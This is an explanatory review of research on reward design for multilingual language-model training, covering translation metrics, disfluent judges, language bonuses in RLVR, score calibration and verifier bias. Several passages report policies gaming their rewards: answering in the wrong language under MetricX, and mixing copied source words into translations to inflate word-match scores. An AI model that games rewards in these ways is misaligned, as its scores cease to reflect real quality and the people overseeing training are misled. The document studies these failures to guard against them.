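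The table shows what each check contributed for LLaMAX. spBLEU measures overlap with human translations. xCOMET is another neural metric, and the researchers gave translations in the wrong language its minimum score. Both scores are averages for translation out of seven major languages.

| Training reward | Wrong language (%) | Tokens per translation | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7 | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
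| MetricX | 92.4 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0 | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| WALAR | 4.4 | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The third row is the most worrying because overlap with human translations fell below that of the untrained model, even though the language check fixed the obvious failure and xCOMET rose five points above its starting value. A team using only neural metrics would have thought the training had worked. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the drop to padding, since human translations average 62 tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation because the untrained model's translations were even longer than the trained model's.

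Word matching gave policies a new way to exploit the reward. They could mix source words into the translation, since a copied word matches itself, and the language detector often missed this. The researchers added a second tool that finds the mixed-in segments and hides them before matches are counted. Translation quality also depended on the weight, which was set to 20. On validation data, raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, but at a weight of 25 the score fell to 16.7. Tuning the weight this way requires human translations, although the training itself does not.

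The gains with the full reward look real. Over 1,414 language directions, LLaMAX's average spBLEU rose from 17.3 to 19.5, and its score from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in the training reward, rose from 57 to 67. Human annotators preferred the trained model's translations from English into Kannada in 51% of cases and the original model's in about 10%. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 24%. Two other models had smaller spBLEU gains of 0.5 and 1.0 points.

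Much of the improvement was possible without reinforcement learning. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues sampled 32 translations per sentence, picked the best by the WALAR reward and fine-tuned LLaMAX on them. This raised spBLEU to 18.8, about 70% of the full gain. NLLB-200, an older 1.3-billion-parameter model built for translation, still scored higher than any of the trained models, at 24.3.

The experiment confirms that a policy will switch language when the reward allows it. A language offset might not cause the same switch in open-ended instruction-following, because the user's prompt, which the chat reward model also sees, usually indicates the right language for the response.

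### Fluency under a disfluent judge

A policy might also learn bad grammar or awkward phrasing from a judge that is weak in the language. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* tested this on open-ended requests in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. The policy was NorMistral 11B, which had extra pretraining on Norwegian. Mistral Nemo 12B, a chat model that writes poor Norwegian, provided the reward by grading answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, with a human-written English answer as a guide. The reward included no explicit protection for fluency.

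Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the trained policy had a win rate of 91.8% against its own judge and 67.5% (plus or minus about seven points) against a copy of NorMistral fine-tuned on machine-translated answers.

The researchers then trained policies with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39% to 84%, but the policies' fluency ranged only from 92% to 94% and was almost uncorrelated with the judges' (correlation 0.067). In a longer run, fluency stayed near 93% through about 60,000 training samples. The scorer's rankings matched the native speakers' majority on 85.5% of the pairs with a clear winner. However, both the scorer and the policy were built from NorMistral, so the scorer might favour NorMistral's style.

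These results make sense if the judges' scores depended little on fluency. The policy trained only on its own answers, which were already fluent, so training would favour worse Norwegian only if it scored higher. Translated text reduced fluency more than a disfluent judge did. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned NorMistral on 1,000 English conversations to teach it the chat format. When they machine-translated those conversations into Norwegian first, the final policy's fluency fell from 94.2% to 91.0%.

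The Korean team can therefore train a policy to write good Korean using a judge that doesn't write it well, as long as the judge understands Korean and the policy already writes well.

After the English fine-tuning, the policy answered some Norwegian prompts in English, but within the first 50 steps of the longer run it learned to answer consistently in Norwegian. This judge evidently gave higher scores to answers in the user's language, unlike MetricX.

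### Rewarding the right answer in the wrong language

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so training doesn't need a learned reward model. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has its own language problem, because a correct answer earns the reward whatever language the reasoning is in.

In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The table shows averages over these languages for two of the models.

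| Model and training | Correct (%) | Reasoning in the question's language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before training | 31.2 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Reward for correctness | 41.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Correctness, plus 0.1 for the right language | 32.0 | 81.0 | 24.1 |
| R3S | 36.2 | 99.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
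| Correctness, plus 0.1 for the right language | 55.6 | 99.9 | 55.5 |
| R3S | 63.7 | 100.0 | 63.7 |

This can hardly be called exploitation, because the reward correctly identified right answers and the policy reasoned in whichever language produced the most of them. But that does not help a user who wants to follow the reasoning in Thai.

Adding a bonus of 0.1 for using the right language mostly fixed the problem but lowered accuracy. It failed completely for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Korean, where 38.9% of the answers were correct but none of the correct answers had Korean reasoning. The bonus may have been too small, since it only makes up for a ten-point loss of accuracy, and even R3S reached just 26.2% in Korean. By the same calculation, however, the bonus should have failed in Japanese, but it worked.

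GRPO's normalisation could explain the success in Japanese. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two are in Japanese, those two score 0.1 and the others 0. After division by the standard deviation, the Japanese answers get an advantage of +1.7, the same as they would get if the bonus were 1. But the bonus works only if the policy sometimes reasons in the right language, and the small model may have written too little Korean for the bonus to reinforce.

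R3S gives a correct answer a reward of 1 only if the reasoning is in the right language, follows the format and avoids endless repetition. A wrong answer that meets these conditions gets 0.1, and everything else gets 0. R3S also trains the model to translate English problems, using only those it can reliably solve in English. When every attempt in the target language fails, the model gets the opening of one of its own correct English solutions as a hint. On Qwen3-4B, R3S reached 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a baseline that trained on translation and reasoning together without the filter or the hints, so those two additions account for 3.4 points.

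R3S avoids neural metrics in its translation training because they can score a wrong translation above a correct one. In one example, COMET, a metric related to xCOMET, gave 0.872 to a translation that changed "parallelogram" to "quadrilateral" and 0.831 to the correct one, although the change removes a fact needed to solve the problem. R3S instead rewards a translation if the model can still solve the translated problem at least once in several attempts. In principle, this reward could also be exploited, because a translation that gave away part of the solution would earn it.

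In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) compared two language rewards on puzzles and mathematics, using nine models and eleven training languages. A correct answer earned 1 point, and only correct answers could earn a further half point for format and another half point for the language of the reasoning. The "native" setting rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt, and the "English" setting rewarded reasoning in English. In preliminary runs in low-resource languages, some policies had collapsed or overfitted to the format reward, and the researchers say this reward design avoided both problems.

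They used the native setting only where the starting model already reasoned in the target language at least 2.5% of the time, which fits the explanation for the Korean failure. In the training languages, 94.9% of the native policies' reasoning was in the target language. English reasoning was 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate, depending on the model, and the gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Reasoning in the user's language therefore seems to reduce accuracy fairly little for a French or German assistant.

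### Calibrating scores across languages

A language condition doesn't help when a method deliberately compares answers in different languages, as Guo and colleagues' method does. Their reward is the similarity between an answer and a reference answer, measured with a multilingual embedding model. Equivalent texts get different similarity scores depending on the language pair, a problem similar to the language offset in reward models.

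Their first correction subtracts the difference in averages:

r = s − λ(μ_pair − μ_all).

Here s is the raw similarity, μ_pair is the average similarity of equivalent texts in those two languages, μ_all is the average over all language pairs, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the reference is in English, and the average similarity of equivalent texts is 0.9 when both are in English, 0.7 when one is in Arabic, and 0.8 over all pairs. With λ at 1, an English answer with a raw score of 0.80 drops to 0.70 and an Arabic answer with a raw score of 0.68 rises to 0.78, so the Arabic answer now ranks first.

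Subtracting an average can't correct differences in spread, and in tests by Zhou, Resck and colleagues it left about a third of the gap between languages. Guo and colleagues' second correction replaces each score with its rank among typical scores for the same language pair, so it also adjusts for spread. Under both corrections, an answer that isn't in the assigned language gets zero.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method raised the average over five benchmarks from 28.6 to 32.2, compared with 30.4 for ordinary GRPO. On Llama-3.2-1B, the two methods were nearly level, at 22.3 and 22.2. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of calibration, because the full method also learns which languages to sample. It samples more often from languages with higher average rewards, so it could bring back the original problem by favouring a language that calibration leaves slightly overrated.

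The idea would need some adaptation for a preference-trained reward model, because open-ended requests rarely come with reference answers. A team could estimate the offsets by scoring careful translations of the same good answers, but it would still need to check whether bad answers have the same offsets.

### When a rule rejects correct answers

Checking answers by rule should prevent a policy from earning reward with a persuasive wrong answer, but Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, found that it can reject correct answers. They sampled eight answers per language to each of 80 school-level maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and checked whether each answer exactly matched the stored one. They treated a more careful check, which recognises different ways of writing the same number, as the ground truth.

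The exact-match rule never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected many correct ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers it rejected.

| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 64.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 34.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

The causes were trivial formatting differences. Qwen3-8B often put its Japanese answers in angle brackets, which accounted for 307 of its 308 rejected answers in that language. For the other two models, the rule rejected English answers mostly because of bold type or mathematical delimiters. On a fixed set of artificial answers, the rule's error rate was about 71% in all three languages, so that test did not reveal the imbalance. As with learned reward models, the errors depended on what the policy wrote.

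Rejecting correct answers weakens training. If one of four Japanese answers is correct and accepted, two are correct but rejected because they are in brackets, and one is wrong, GRPO gives the accepted answer an advantage of +1.7 and each of the others −0.6. The policy learns to avoid the bracketed solutions as strongly as the wrong one. If all the correct answers are in brackets, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

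Zhou, Jiang and Zhou warn that such a reward would suppress correct Japanese reasoning. The policy might instead learn to drop the brackets, the easiest way to earn the reward. Their training test is too small to show which would happen. After GRPO, correct answers rose from 44 to 50 out of 68, while the gap in reward errors between the most and least affected languages widened from 42 to 50 percentage points.

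The rule is much easier to fix than a learned reward model. Comparing numbers instead of strings would have recovered 95% of Qwen3-8B's rejected Japanese answers. In a separate test, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to give a bare number removed the rule's language bias. The model was still 15 points less accurate in Japanese than in English, which suggests a real difference in ability.

Part of that difference came from choosing badly among the answers. On a new set of 250 problems, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou picked among the Japanese answers by also counting how often the same number appeared in the English and Chinese attempts. For Llama, this closed 88% of the gap between a simple majority vote in Japanese and always picking a correct answer when there was one. The method needs no labels or training, but it doesn't work for open-ended answers because they can't be matched exactly across languages.

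### Gains in one language, losses in another

Even an accurate reward can have uneven effects across languages. On new examples of the puzzles used in training, Dobler and colleagues found that training in any of the eleven languages improved the average results in all the others. Spanish training raised French accuracy by 24.6 points, almost as much as French training did (25.6). Swahili gained less from training in other languages. Swahili training raised its accuracy by 32.2 points, while training in Telugu, the next most effective language, raised it by 20.5. Training on a mix of all eleven languages raised it by 20.7 points, probably because only one prompt in eleven was in Swahili.

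Despite these gains, certain combinations of model and training language led to sharp drops in performance on other languages or unfamiliar tasks, even as performance improved elsewhere. Similarly, in the R3S experiments with the 0.1 language bonus, Qwen3-4B became slightly more accurate on average in the five target languages, but the share of English problems it solved with English reasoning fell from 51.4% to 39.7%. Training with the correctness reward alone instead raised that share to 65.8%.
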